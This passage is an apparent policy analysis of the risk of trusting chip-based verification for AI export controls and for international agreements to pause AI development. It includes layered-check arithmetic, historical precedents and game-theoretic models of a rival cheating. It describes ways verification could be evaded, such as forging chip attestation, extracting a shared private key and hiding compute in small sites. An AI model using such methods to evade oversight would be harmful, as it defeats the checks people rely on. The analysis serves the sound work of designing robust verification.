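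CSET proposes a ping system "supplemented by physical inspections to investigate leads", and Feldgoise calls inspections useful "especially for follow-on enforcement". An agency that took this advice would keep its inspectors but send them where pings looked suspicious, so it would still miss anyone who forged pings successfully.

The obvious remedy is to reserve some visits for randomly chosen sites with clean reports. If 2% of those sites were forging, 114 random visits would give a 90% chance of finding at least one. The bureau might resist such a quota. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General recommended that the bureau work out how many high-risk shipments to check, but the bureau refused, saying that a fixed number would encourage staff to rush. The auditors replied that the bureau already sets annual targets. Rushing is a real danger in random visits, since an inspector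 who expects to find nothing may not look very hard.

### Cases where trust in one source reduced others

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states have not diverted nuclear material to weapons, has deliberately cut back some inspections. Its *Safeguards Glossary* normally sets a goal of detecting any diversion of spent reactor fuel within three months, which means verifying the fuel about four times a year. The agency can relax this goal if it concludes that a state has no undeclared nuclear activities. It bases that conclusion on wider declarations, access to more sites, environmental samples and satellite images. Under the resulting "integrated safeguards", the goal can become one year, so one scheduled verification can replace four, though the agency adds some inspections at random or short notice.

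Spent fuel can't be used in a bomb until someone extracts the plutonium, and the agency has concluded that the state has no secret plant for doing so. According to the glossary, turning the plutonium in spent fuel into weapon components takes an estimated one to three months. If the agency is wrong about the plant, the longer interval could let the state finish long before the next annual verification.

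The IAEA therefore treats confidence from some sources as a reason to collect less evidence from another, which is the substitution at issue. But its confidence comes from several kinds of evidence, much of which its own inspectors collect, whereas a chip's report comes from a device in the rival's possession. There is also no public evidence that any state has exploited the longer interval.

In Iraq, American intelligence agencies came to depend on one source, the United Nations inspectors who worked there from 1991 until December 1998, without adopting a policy of doing so. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence (2004), in its *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq*, concluded that the agencies had relied too heavily on the inspectors and had not developed enough collection of their own to supplement the inspectors' work or to replace it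 when they left. After 1998 the agencies had no human sources of their own reporting from inside Iraq on its weapons programmes. In 2002 they judged that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, but investigators found no stockpiles after the invasion.

Iraq differs from a case of secretly broken verification because the inspectors' departure was public, and the agencies' mistake was to believe in weapons that did not exist rather than to miss real ones. But it does show how slowly intelligence recovers. The agencies knew in December 1998 that they had lost their best source, and nearly four years later they had not replaced it. A government that discovered a secret break in a chip mechanism could send inspectors abroad within weeks, but it might need years to recruit an informant in a rival's data centre.

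A spy who passes a lie detector test is a better parallel to a forged clean report. The US National Research Council (2003), in *The Polygraph and Lie Detection*, warned that overconfidence in the test could lead agencies to relax other safeguards, such as reinvestigating employees and watching for security violations. It considered a hypothetical workforce of 10,000 that included 10 spies. If examiners set the test so that only about 40 people failed, eight of the 10 spies would pass. The council also worried that spies might learn to beat the test. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed polygraphs in 1986 and 1991 while he was selling secrets to Moscow.

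The council warned about lost vigilance but did not measure it at any agency. Experts had also argued in public about the polygraph for decades, so its users had good reason to doubt it. Officials may trust a cryptographic signature more than those users trusted the polygraph.

Psychologists have measured a similar loss of vigilance in the laboratory. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, had volunteers carry out several simulated flight tasks at once, one of which was to catch any engine fault that an automatic monitoring system missed. They caught about a third of these faults when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about four fifths when it kept switching between high and low. When monitoring the engines was their only task, they caught nearly all the faults in either case. Complacency was therefore a problem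 for people busy with other tasks, as the specialists who choose the bureau's end-use checks are.

*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) compared volunteers who had accurate gauges and an automated aid with volunteers who had only the gauges. Those with the aid did much worse on events it failed to announce, missing 41% of them, while those without it missed 3%.

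The participants were volunteers at a screen, with no opponent trying to deceive them and no supervisor ordering spot checks, so the percentages should not be applied to an export agency. But the experiments show that people can neglect good evidence available to them when a usually reliable machine gives no alert, even if nobody has cut their budget.

### The arithmetic of layers

Keeping several checks is valuable because a violation goes undetected only if all of them miss it. A government might monitor a rival with location checks, inspections and intelligence, each of which misses 30% of violations. If their failures are independent, all three miss a violation only 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7% of the time.

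| Checks in use | Share missed if all work | Share missed if the location check is secretly broken |
|---|---|---|
| Location check, inspections and intelligence | 2.7% | 9% |
| Location check and one other | 9% | 30% |
| Location check alone | 30% | 100% |

With inspections and intelligence but no location check, the government would miss 9%. Adding a secretly broken location check doesn't change that figure if the government keeps inspections and intelligence, but it would miss everything if it dropped them.

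Dropping both is a poor bargain even if the location check works, because the miss rate rises from 9% to 30%. To justify replacing a human check, the mechanism has to be a good deal better than the check it replaces. If it misses only 5% when it works, and *b* is the chance of a secret break, it misses 0.05 + 0.95*b* on average. Replacing one human check then improves detection as long as *b* is below 26%, but replacing both improves it only if *b* is below 4%. (Neither figure counts the money saved.)

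Assuming that inspections miss only 30% of violations is generous. If inspectors reach 1% of shipments and recognise diversion 70% of the time, they catch 0.7% of violations. Abolishing such inspections would directly raise the government's overall miss rate only from 8.9% to 9%. Inspections are useful mainly for exposing a false location check, because finding one diverted shipment can discredit thousands of clean reports.

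Sending inspectors only to flagged sites also makes a broken location check more harmful. Suppose a violation counts as proven only once an inspector confirms it. If the location check flags 70% of violations and inspectors confirm 70% of those, they catch 49% and miss 51%. If the two checks worked separately and inspectors could reach every site, they would miss 9%. If somebody secretly breaks the location check, the separate checks miss 30% of violations, while inspectors sent only to flagged sites miss all of them, even though the agency has kept its full inspection staff.

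#### When layers share a flaw

Multiplying the miss rates is valid only if the checks fail independently. Suppose each still misses 30% of violations, but in 10% of cases a single cause makes all three miss the violation, and otherwise they fail independently. The combined miss rate is then 11%, about four times the 2.7% that multiplication gives.

Chip mechanisms are particularly likely to share flaws. A location check, a usage meter and a licensing system could all depend on the same private key inside the chip. An agency could count these as three layers even though an attacker could defeat them all by extracting that key. Human checks can also lose their independence, for example if analysts use location reports to decide which satellite images to examine.

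### The six-layer proposal

The main reply is that no sensible government would rely on one mechanism. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six "largely independent" layers for checking how states use thousands of AI chips over several months. Together, the layers must show that declared uses follow the rules and that there is no large undeclared use. The proposal draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews.

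| Layer | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its activity for confidential analysis | Severe security problems, including untrusted suppliers |
| Network taps | Devices vetted by both sides intercept data passing between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
| Analog sensors | Meters estimate total computation from signs such as power use, for comparison with declared work | Unsolved technical problems; probably needs separate trusted computers |
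| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations and have a reason to | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Questioning may expose inconsistencies | Accomplices may lie successfully |
| National intelligence | Agencies use human sources, hacking and intercepted signals | Outsiders find the results hard to verify |

If each of the six layers independently missed 30% of violations, all six together would miss 0.07%. A secret break in one layer would raise this to only 0.24%, which makes a layered system like this a good safeguard against a secretly broken mechanism.

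The six-layer system doesn't exist yet, though. Baker and colleagues expect the on-chip and off-chip layers to remain open to circumvention until research and infrastructure have advanced substantially. The three layers that depend on people need relatively little preparation. A government that cut inspections and intelligence collection now, expecting a six-layer system later, would give up most of what is ready in exchange for mechanisms that still need work.

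The six layers may also be less independent than they appear. A small, loyal team could hide a violation from whistleblower programmes, interviewers and human intelligence sources. A state that controls the building where the chips are kept might be able to interfere with the chips, the taps and the sensors. In the worst case, the six layers would work as only two. If each of these two groups missed 30% of violations, the system would miss 9%, or 30% if one group were secretly broken.

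Designers can reduce this overlap. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a system in which the two sides don't have to trust any of the same digital parts. It relies on repeating computations, comparing the results and physically monitoring the equipment. A power meter can also help reveal false reports made with a chip's stolen key, because electricity consumption doesn't depend on the key. An independent check like this is more useful than another layer that uses the same key.

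Keeping all the layers after they are built may be harder. Baker and colleagues express confidence in the whole system partly because each layer, if fully implemented, could verify compliance on its own. A finance ministry could instead ask why it should pay for all six. The ministry would be most likely to cut layers that are expensive and rarely find anything, which after several years of clean reports would probably include inspections and intelligence collection. The case for keeping these two is even stronger under an agreement to pause AI development, since a rival's covert compute may include chips that have never sent a report. A legislature that wants the redundancy would have to specifically require and fund the human checks, because an agency free to choose could cite CSET's figures to justify keeping only the pings.

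## Pausing or limiting AI development while a rival cheats

Pausing AI development is probably the largest concession a government would ever make based on trust in a verification mechanism. Suppose the United States and China agree to stop all training runs above a certain size. Each side's chips send signed reports of their work, which both governments treat as the main evidence of compliance. One government then learns to forge these reports. It continues its large training runs, while the other sees no violations in the reports and keeps its own runs paused.

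Politicians already worry that a rival would not pause when they did. *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies* (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) quotes Vice President JD Vance on whether the United States would pause if the risks became intolerable. He did not know, because China might not pause too: "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" A working verification mechanism would let Washington find out. A secretly broken one would lead Washington to believe that China had paused when it had not, and to act on that belief.

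### What attestation would have to prove

A location check cannot show that a state has paused, because a chip can train a forbidden system without moving. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore describes "compute accounting", in which each declared data centre keeps a registry of what its chips have done and shows that too few chip-hours are left over for a forbidden run. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If it accounts for 7 million of them, the remaining 200,000 are enough to run only about 278 chips all month. But a site that can forge the registry can record forbidden training as ordinary customer service, so that no hours seem to be missing.

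Inspectors could check the registry by repeating a sample of the declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, or by limiting the connections between groups of chips so that the chips can answer users' requests but cannot train efficiently together. Both methods need access to the site or new infrastructure. Walking through the building isn't enough because, as Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse point out, computations leave no physical trace. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, can measure how far a state has enriched its uranium.

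They also see difficulty in deciding how often to inspect. Nuclear inspectors can work from a state's "breakout time", the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Nobody can predict AI progress well enough to calculate an equivalent. This is one reason they favour flexHEGs, which could block a forbidden computation as well as report it.

Aarne and Petrie distinguish agreements based on verification, where chips only report what they do, from agreements based on rulesets, where chips block forbidden work. A state that discovers cheating can restart its own programme at once under a verification agreement, but under a ruleset agreement its chips still enforce the limit, so a rival that has found a way around the rules has a larger advantage.

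Few researchers would rely on attestation alone to verify a treaty. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for AI agreements. Seven include on-site inspectors, and only four include on-chip verification. Attestation would become the main evidence if a state refused to admit inspectors, or if governments cut the human checks after some years of clean reports.

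The technology isn't ready for that role either. Harack, Trager and colleagues judge in *Verification for International AI Governance* that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today, but could after five years of serious effort. A government that wanted a pause in 2027 would therefore have to rely mostly on people to verify it.

### How fast a cheat closes the gap

Suppose a cheating party works at a fraction *f* of its normal speed for *T* months before anyone finds out. It gains *f* × *T* months of progress on a party that has stopped completely, and overtakes it if that gain is larger than the other party's lead.

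A cheat that starts three months behind and goes undetected for a year gains 2.4 months if *f* is 0.2, which leaves it slightly behind. If *f* is 0.4, it gains 4.8 months and finishes the year 1.8 months ahead. The time needed to overtake is the lead divided by *f*, which is 15 months in the first case and 7.5 in the second. A cheat that starts ahead extends its lead.

This treats the cheat's speed as constant, and there are reasons to expect it to change. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models a follower that advances partly through its own research and partly by picking up the leader's methods. When the leader stops, there is less and less left to pick up. The follower in Gan's example starts six months behind, gets 81% of its initial progress from the leader, and needs 12 months to catch up. So even a follower working openly at full effort would average only half its usual pace.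 (The six and the 12 months are inputs that Gan takes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. They are not measurements.)

Growth in computing power, however, makes a year of undetected cheating much more dangerous late in a pause than at the beginning. During a pause, companies would keep buying chips to serve customers, and a cheat could use those chips for research. Gan assumes that computing power doubles every six months. After two years of pause, the follower would need only 5.7 months to catch up instead of 12. If it had as much computing power as the leader from the start, it would need 4.4 months.

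### How much computing power a cheat could use

In Gan's calibration, quadrupling the computing power devoted to research only doubles the speed of research. A cheat with a quarter of its usual computing power would then still work at half speed. The table applies this rule to a rival whose full-speed programme used one million H100-equivalents for research. (An H100-equivalent is as much computing power as one Nvidia H100.)

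| H100-equivalents used secretly | Speed *f* | Progress in a year | Time to close a three-month gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.10 | 1.2 months | 30 months |
| 40,000 | 0.20 | 2.4 months | 15 months |
| 100,000 | 0.32 | 3.8 months | 9.5 months |
| 160,000 | 0.40 | 4.8 months | 7.5 months |
| 1,000,000 | 1.00 | 12 months | 3 months |

The million is an assumption. If the full-speed programme used four million, the same hidden chips would give half the speed.

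#### Chips that nobody has declared

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that if a state actively hides its facilities, nobody can rule out covert sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think sites at the upper end would be hard to conceal. Satellites reliably detect data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts (roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents), mainly by their cooling equipment. A site a tenth of that size has cooling equipment like that of a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 H100-equivalents fits in a 12-metre container.

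Researchers can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, and could probably trace many of the others. That leaves something like a million unaccounted for, which is a very rough upper limit on how many one state could have hidden in a single programme. It would be surprising if a state had hidden them all.

Other estimates fall in a similar range. The AI Futures Project thinks the United States and China together could locate 98.5% of existing chips, according to *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a summary of the group's proposal for a joint agreement on the blog Astral Codex Ten. If one state held the other 1.5% of those 20.2 million chips, it would have about 300,000. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that smugglers had moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents to China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000.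 Many of these are presumably in ordinary commercial use, so a secret state project could not simply collect them all.

A cheating rival could also spread its chips over many small sites and train one system across them. A draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would let owners keep up to 16 H100s without registering them. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* concedes that an evader could collect thousands of chips in groups below the limit and deny doing anything forbidden if inspectors found one group.

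In *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, Parshall (2026) looks for such groups by their electricity use. Sixteen H100s with their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts around the clock, as much as 20 American households. That load would stand out on a home's meter and on most business meters, but not on a large factory's, so inspectors would have to visit such sites. Parshall estimates that in many scenarios the number of visits would be on the same scale as American workplace-safety inspections, which number about 30,000 a year.

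This evidence does not come from the chips, so it would still be usable if attestation were broken. But Parshall has in mind private groups hiding on the American grid. A cheating state controls its own electricity companies and could give a foreign inspector false records.

#### Declared chips with false reports

All these estimates concern chips that inspectors do not know about. They probably understate what a secret break makes possible, because a state that can forge attestation can cheat with the chips it has declared, without hiding any.

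Gan assumes that a laboratory at full speed uses half its computing power for research to make its systems more capable. Suppose a rival has two million H100-equivalents and used one million of them for this research before the pause. If it secretly resumes research with a tenth of its total stock, or 200,000, it progresses at 45% of full speed and closes a three-month gap in less than seven months. The chips are in known buildings and draw the expected amount of electricity, so satellite images and power records may look normal.

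As with smuggling, the scale of cheating depends on the attack. Aarne and Petrie expect tampering by hand to free chips only gradually, but they cannot rule out a software flaw that frees a very large number almost at once.

#### How long it might last

There are more estimates of *f* than of *T*. Parshall aims for discovery within two years because that is about how long the longest worthwhile training run would last if chips improved by 6% a year during a pause, methods by 50% and spending by 3%. Anything longer would be overtaken by a later run with better chips and methods. In two years, 20,000 H100s could finish a run of 10²⁷ arithmetic operations, which is the strictest limit in some proposals and a thousand times the limit in MIRI's draft.

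Two years is only a target, though, and an inspector who met it might still be too late. By the square-root rule above, a cheater with 20,000 H100s makes 0.14 months of progress per month. Over 24 months, it would make 3.4 months of progress, just enough to overtake a paused rival with a three-month lead.

The AI Futures Project is more optimistic. According to Astral Codex Ten, it estimates that a cheat that hid 1.5% of the world's computing power would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. The square-root rule gives a broadly similar result. The cheat would work at 12% of the speed of a programme that used all the world's chips, and would make about 15 months of that programme's progress in ten years. But the estimate concerns hidden chips, and forged reports from declared chips could shorten the time needed considerably.

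A cheating rival would progress even more slowly under the model in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025). In that model, the rate of progress depends on how fast computing power is growing, so halving that growth halves the rate of progress. A rival with a fixed stock of hidden chips would therefore slow towards a standstill. The model excludes the possibility that AI speeds up its own development through better software alone. This is a large exclusion, since many people want a pause because they fear exactly that.

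### What a month of progress is worth

Whether a few months matter depends on how fast AI is improving. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tracks their "time horizon". A system with a one-hour time horizon succeeds half the time on tasks that take a skilled person an hour. The best public systems reached about one hour in March 2025, and the figure has grown quickly since. Suppose it doubles every four months, and the best system has a 24-hour time horizon when a pause begins.

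Each month of progress then adds 19% to the length of task a system can do, so a system three months ahead can do tasks 1.7 times as long. If the party that stops has the 24-hour system, a rival three months behind has a 14-hour one. After a year of cheating, the rival reaches 22 hours at *f* = 0.2 and 33 hours at *f* = 0.4. An advantage of 33 hours to 24 would be useful in business or in cyberattacks, but it probably would not decide a contest between great powers.

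The same gap could matter much more if the pause came later. Gan's scenario runs from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed this takes 18 months, but half of the progress happens in the last three because better systems speed up the research. A three-month gap at that point would be the difference between a system halfway along the scale and one that surpasses human scientists in every field.

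A broken pause is therefore most dangerous when the parties stop close to a level of AI that would give its owner decisive power. Unfortunately, governments are also most likely to agree to a pause when they think they are close to that level.

### Why a secret break makes cheating worthwhile

A rival that could cheat might not. Aarne and Petrie use a simple game to work out when two states would both prefer to keep an agreement. Each state gets 1 if both comply, *W* if it wins a race without a catastrophe, and 0 if it loses or the race ends in catastrophe. Let *d* be the chance of catastrophe in a race, and *p* the chance that the first to cheat goes on to win. As soon as a state detects cheating, it abandons the agreement and races too.

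A state that cheats can expect *W*(1 − *d*)*p*, so the agreement holds if this is less than 1. Aarne and Petrie suggest *W* = 1.5 and *d* = 0.1 as reasonable values. Cheating then pays only if *p* is above 0.74. If states value winning at 2, the threshold falls to 0.56, and a fear of catastrophe of about 33% brings it back to 0.75. If *d* is greater than 1 − 1/*W*, which is one third when *W* is 1.5, cheating never pays at all. (The paper prints this last threshold as 1/*W*, which does not follow from its own inequality.)

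They take the 10% chance of catastrophe partly from a survey of 2,778 machine-learning researchers, whose median answer put the chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction at 5% or more. They raised that figure because a race without any coordination should be riskier than the future those researchers had in mind. They chose 1.5 as a compromise, and a state that wanted as much territory and as many resources as possible might value winning at 2 to 10.

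The agreement depends on quick detection. If each side can discover cheating within weeks and respond, a cheater gains little, and *p* stays close to 0.5. A secret break removes that assumption and leaves the others in place. If *p* rises to 0.9, a cheater can expect 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 ≈ 1.2, which is better than complying. So a rival that was sincere when it signed could start cheating once its laboratory found the flaw.

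The side that stopped can expect only 1.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.14, compared with 0.68 in an open race with even odds and 1 in a pause that both sides keep. Relative to the race, it therefore gains about 0.32 from a working pause and loses 0.54 from a broken one. The earlier formula gives a break-even probability of 0.32/(0.32 + 0.54), or about 38%.

The break-even probability depends on how large an advantage the cheat gets, but it stays between 33% and 50%. A rational rival cheats only if *p* is above 0.74. At that point, the other side's loss from a broken pause equals its gain from a working one, so the break-even probability is 50%. It falls to 33% if the cheat is certain to win. On these payoffs, a government that would otherwise be in an even race should refuse to pause if it thinks the chance that its rival can secretly break the mechanism is above 50%, and accept if it is below 33%.

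A government that agrees to pause or limit AI development cannot easily avoid the risk of a secretly broken mechanism the way an export agency can, by installing the mechanism without giving anything up. The purpose of the agreement is to stop large training runs, so a government that quietly continued its own would be cheating.

Gan reaches a compatible result with a model in which monitoring costs money. An agreement is worth keeping as long as the monitoring needed to deter secret progress costs no more than either side gains from cooperating. It needs more monitoring as chips accumulate and the time to respond shrinks. In Gan's example, the agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to 31.8 months, and doubling it makes the agreement unsustainable from the first day. If a hidden flaw meant that each dollar of monitoring bought only half the detection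 the government believed, it would have roughly the same effect as doubling the cost, and both governments could be renewing an agreement that no longer gave one of them any reason to comply.

### A broken pause compared with an open race

Whether a secretly broken pause is worse than having no mechanism depends on what would happen without a mechanism. Vance's remark suggests that the United States would not pause, and China would have the same doubts about the United States. Both would most likely continue at full speed.

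| Over one year | Rival's progress | Own progress | Own lead at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open race | 12 months | 12 months | 3 months |
| Pause that both sides keep | 0 | 0 | 3 months |
| Pause with a rival cheating at *f* = 0.2 | 2.4 months | 0 | 0.6 months |
| Pause with a rival cheating at *f* = 0.4 | 4.8 months | 0 | 1.8 months behind |

Both broken pauses are worse than the race for a government that mainly fears its rival's dominance, as the last column shows. For a government that mainly fears anybody building dangerous AI, the rival's progress matters more, and both broken pauses are much better because the most advanced programme in the world moves at less than half the speed it would in a race.

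Aarne and Petrie's game cannot represent the second view, because it treats losing to a rival as being as bad as a catastrophe. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic, since a state would probably rather be conquered by people than destroyed by AI. The next table therefore gives losing a separate value. It assumes that the cheat wins 90% of the time in a broken pause and that the cheat's slower programme has a 10% chance of ending in catastrophe.

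| Value of losing to the rival | Chance that a race ends in catastrophe | Value of an open race | Value of a secretly broken pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.68 | 0.14 |
| 0 | 75% | 0.19 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 10% | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.50 | 0.54 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 0.25 | 0.54 |

If losing to the rival is worth nothing, racing is better than a broken pause even when the race has a 75% chance of ending in catastrophe. If losing is worth half as much as a lasting peace, the broken pause is better once that chance exceeds 46%. Gan's main scenario, which follows the AI Futures Project, uses 75%, and the lower case uses 25%. People who accept the 75% figure should therefore prefer even a broken pause, unless they think losing is nearly as bad as extinction, while those who accept 25% should prefer the race.

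#### Whether a secret programme would be safer

The case for a broken pause also depends on the assumption that a slow secret programme is less dangerous than a race. If both were equally likely to end in catastrophe, the race would be better in every row.

There is a good argument that slowing a cheating rival helps. In Gan's model, a year of safety research reduces the danger at every later level of capability to 36% of what it would have been. At *f* = 0.2, the rival takes five years to make the progress it would otherwise have made in one, and the side that has stopped can use that time to continue its safety research and publish the results. Even a rival that cheats has good reason to read them, since it doesn't want to lose control of its own system.

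Secrecy removes some of this advantage. A covert team cannot invite outside experts to test its work, and it has a reason to hurry before someone exposes it. Gan assumes that a follower learns only half as much from its safety research as the leader does. Baker and colleagues argue that if one country develops a system carelessly and loses control of it, everyone suffers, so a second country's restraint may put it at a disadvantage without reducing the danger much.

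The most dangerous moment might come after the cheating is discovered. Aarne and Petrie warn of a "compute overhang" in agreements that only verify. Both sides would have many chips that the agreement had kept away from dangerous work, and they could switch them all to it at once. The resulting race would start with more computing power and less trust than the one the pause had prevented. A two-year pause that ends this way may have delayed the danger without reducing it.

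The safety argument seems right for a pause that stops well short of dangerous capabilities and lasts long enough for somebody to use the time. It is much weaker if the cheat can reach those capabilities before the pause ends. The AI Futures Project's plan includes a five-year pause from 2035 at about the level of top human experts. A cheat with *f* = 0.2 would make a year of progress in that time. That could be far too much in Gan's scenario, where the last three months at full speed take AI from the halfway point to beyond every human scientist.

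#### Other alternatives to the pause

Without verification, a country with a lead in AI might still slow or pause development on its own. Scher and Thiergart note that the United States might control the pace of frontier AI through domestic rules alone, at least for a while, if strict export controls and strong security around its models preserved its lead. In Gan's example, a leader six months ahead could stop for nearly a year before the follower caught up. The leader would know that the rival was still working and would keep track of the time. A government with this option loses more from a secretly broken agreement, because it gives up a short pause with that knowledge for a long one in which it wrongly believes the rival is complying.

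Both sides might also have broken the mechanism, each unaware that the other had. Each would then be running a secret programme while assuring its public that AI development had stopped, and the race would continue more slowly and without outside scrutiny. If they worked at similar speeds, neither would gain much on the other, so this would cause little of the harm that a one-sided break does.

### The biological weapons precedent

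The Soviet Union cheated on a large scale in biological arms control after the United States had stopped. In November 1969 President Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons and ordered the American stockpile destroyed. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in 1972 and came into force in 1975, with no system of inspections. The Soviet Union signed it, then built up a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet authorities blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had existed.

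Soviet cheating was dangerous, but it was not a reliance harm and does not show the danger of false assurance, because the United States would have given up its biological weapons anyway. It gave them up more than two years before there was a treaty to sign, and the treaty had no verification mechanism that anyone could have trusted. Nixon's advisers thought that biological weapons added little for a country that already had nuclear ones.

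Similarly, if a country stopped developing AI because it thought the next system too dangerous to build, whatever its rivals did, a broken mechanism would not have caused that decision. But most governments expect large military and economic benefits from AI, so they are much less likely to give it up without some assurance about their rivals. A verification mechanism is therefore more likely to be the deciding factor for AI than it was for anthrax.

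The Soviet case also shows how long a closed state can keep a secret. American officials voiced suspicions after Sverdlovsk, but about 15 years passed between the programme's expansion in the early 1970s and Pasechnik's defection. If each of its tens of thousands of employees had had even a 1% chance of exposing it in any year, the secret would have come out almost immediately. But few of them knew the programme's full extent, and those who did had strong reasons to keep quiet. A covert AI programme would need far fewer people, so a government should not count on a whistleblower to expose it within a year.

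Having no mechanism also did harm. Ken Alibek, who became deputy head of the Soviet programme's civilian arm, later wrote that he and his colleagues had not believed Nixon's announcement and thought the Americans had just hidden their work better. Credible inspections might have removed one of the Soviets' justifications for continuing, though nobody can know whether they would have stopped.

#### The protocol that Washington rejected

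In 2001 the United States had to choose between a weak verification mechanism for biological weapons and none. Negotiators in Geneva had spent more than six years drafting a protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention that would have required states to declare relevant laboratories and accept visits. That July the American representative, Donald Mahley, announced that the United States could not support the protocol, and the negotiations collapsed. He said it would not improve America's ability to verify compliance, would do little to deter countries seeking biological weapons, and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

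These objections are mostly that the mechanism does little good and has high running costs, not that relying on it causes harm. The protocol's supporters could reply that even imperfect visits would have made cheating harder. That reply is stronger for biological weapons than for an AI pause, because the United States had no biological weapons left to give up and could have accepted the protocol without a new concession.

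Negotiators in Geneva also knew that a visitor could miss a weapons programme at a vaccine plant, because the same equipment can be used for both. Governments would therefore probably have discounted a visit that found nothing, but they might not discount a signed report from a chip.

### Limiting the harm

A government that wants the benefits of a pause but cannot be sure the verification mechanism works can design the agreement so that a secret break does less damage.

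#### Slowing down instead of stopping

Under a partial cap, the complying side keeps making progress, so the cheat gains on it only by the difference in their speeds. Suppose both sides may continue at a quarter of normal speed, which by the square-root rule takes a sixteenth of the usual research computing power. A cheat that secretly adds 16% of the usual computing power, enough for *f* = 0.4 on its own, reaches 0.47 of normal speed. It gains 2.7 months a year on its rival, compared with 4.8 under a full pause, and needs more than 13 months to close a three-month gap. A cheat that adds 4% gains less than a month a year, compared with 2.4 under a full pause.

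In the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040*, a deal between two countries delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Until the final pause, the countries raise a shared ceiling on capabilities in step, and the plan relies on this continued progress to keep a cheater behind. Rodriguez and Cox, summarising the plan, say that a covert project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the open ones. This protection weakens once everybody stops, because the covert project can then gain on open projects that are no longer advancing.

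The drawback of a slowdown is that both sides continue to approach dangerous capabilities. At a quarter of the normal speed, they still make a full year's progress in four years, which won't reassure people who think the next year of progress could be catastrophic.

#### Keeping the ability to restart

A government that discovers cheating needs time to rebuild its teams and start training again. Meanwhile, the exposed rival has no more reason to hide and can work at full speed, so a slow restart can do more damage than the cheating that preceded it. With *f* = 0.2, a rival that cheats undetected for a year gains 2.4 months. If restarting then takes three months, the rival gains three more, for a total of 5.4, and moves from just behind to well ahead.

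This is a strong reason to keep research staff employed on safety work and to keep data centres running on permitted tasks. But the same readiness creates the overhang that Aarne and Petrie fear, and the rival stays ready too. Gan finds that matched safety research is a less risky way to gain time. If both sides commit to it and can verify it, the agreement in the example lasts 25.5 months instead of 18.9.

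Ruleset agreements need particular care because any party that must approve changes to a flexHEG's rules could veto them. Aarne and Petrie consider how an approver might use this power to hold the whole system hostage. A cheat with a veto could refuse to lift a limit that it was itself evading, while the other side's chips stayed limited. One remedy is to let any party withdraw its own chips from the limit after public notice. This makes open withdrawal easier, but open withdrawal is much less harmful than hidden withdrawal because the rival can respond the same day.

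#### Short renewals

A 12-month expiry date limits a cheat at *f* = 0.2 to 2.4 months of progress, unless the other side renews the agreement on the strength of the same clean reports. In that case, the cheat passes the three-month mark in month 15. Renewal dates help only if governments use them to gather evidence from sources other than the chips, such as surprise inspections, staff interviews, or comparisons of declared work with electricity use. The layers of human checks described earlier matter most at renewal, and a treaty could make renewal depend on completing them.

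How often to check depends on the lead and on how much computing power the rival could secretly use. With a three-month lead and a plausible worst case of *f* = 0.4, a thorough check every six months would, if it worked, catch the cheat after at most 2.4 months of progress. The state would still be ahead if it then restarted development in less than about two weeks. A state with a smaller lead would need more frequent checks or a lower ceiling on the chips each side may run. A state with no lead could not tolerate even one month of undetected cheating, unless the pause stops far enough from decisive capabilities that a small advantage would not matter.

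Governments may find frequent renewals hard to sustain, because each one gives domestic opponents a chance to end the agreement. Arms control deals often fail anyway, according to Astral Codex Ten. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran lasted barely two years in practice, though the American and Russian treaties on strategic weapons held for decades. Frequent renewals suit a government that fears a secretly broken mechanism more than the collapse of the agreement. If it is more afraid of the race that would follow a collapse, it will want a longer term, but it will then lose more if its rival has been cheating all along.

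## How the three effects compare in size

A country could lose its whole lead in AI if a rival broke a pause undetected, but no government is close to agreeing to a pause. An agency that stopped visiting chip buyers with clean reports would lose much less, but it could stop the visits next month without telling anyone. One way to compare these losses is to estimate how many months of progress a rival would gain over three years because a government trusted a secretly broken mechanism.

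| | Easing export controls | Cutting inspections and intelligence | Pausing AI development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that trust causes it in the next few years | Moderate (30%) | High (60%) | Low (5%) |
| Rival's gain over three years if the mechanism is broken | 1.3 months | 1.1 months | 7.2 months |
| How long the break would stay hidden | Probably a year or more | Longest, because fewer people are looking | Months to years |
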